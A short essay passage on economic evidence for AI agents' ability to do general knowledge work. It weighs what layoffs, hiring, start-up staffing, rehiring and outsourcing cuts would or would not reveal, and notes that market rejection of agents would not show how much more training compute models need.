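Layoffs could stay rare, use at most firms light and productivity figures weak for years after a capable agent appeared, while firms reorganized, lawyers settled who was liable and developers bought chips. These signs therefore don't show that models are unable to do general knowledge work. Reduced hiring doesn't show that they can do it, since a tool that doubles each employee's output can also reduce hiring.

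Start-ups are more informative. If new companies with plenty of tokens, no old systems and no legal barriers keep hiring ordinary bookkeepers and analysts, the models probably can't do those jobs. The same is true if established firms give an agent everything a new employee would get and still have someone redo much of its work six months later. Rehiring would be stronger evidence if firms brought people back because of the agents' mistakes rather than because customers or regulators objected. It would also be stronger evidence if agent capacity went unused at prices far below wages while firms kept advertising for remote staff.

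Cuts to outsourcing would become strong evidence that models are already good enough for general knowledge work if the cuts spread from well-defined contracts to work that depends on knowing the client. Firms sending out AI agents' work without reading it would also be evidence, if their error rates stayed as low as before.

Even if AI agents clearly failed in the market, that wouldn't show how much more training compute the models need. One firm might reject an agent because it misread invoices, and another because it forgot what it had learned about the warehouse months earlier. Both firms would be counted as non-adopters, but a larger training run might fix only the misread invoices.
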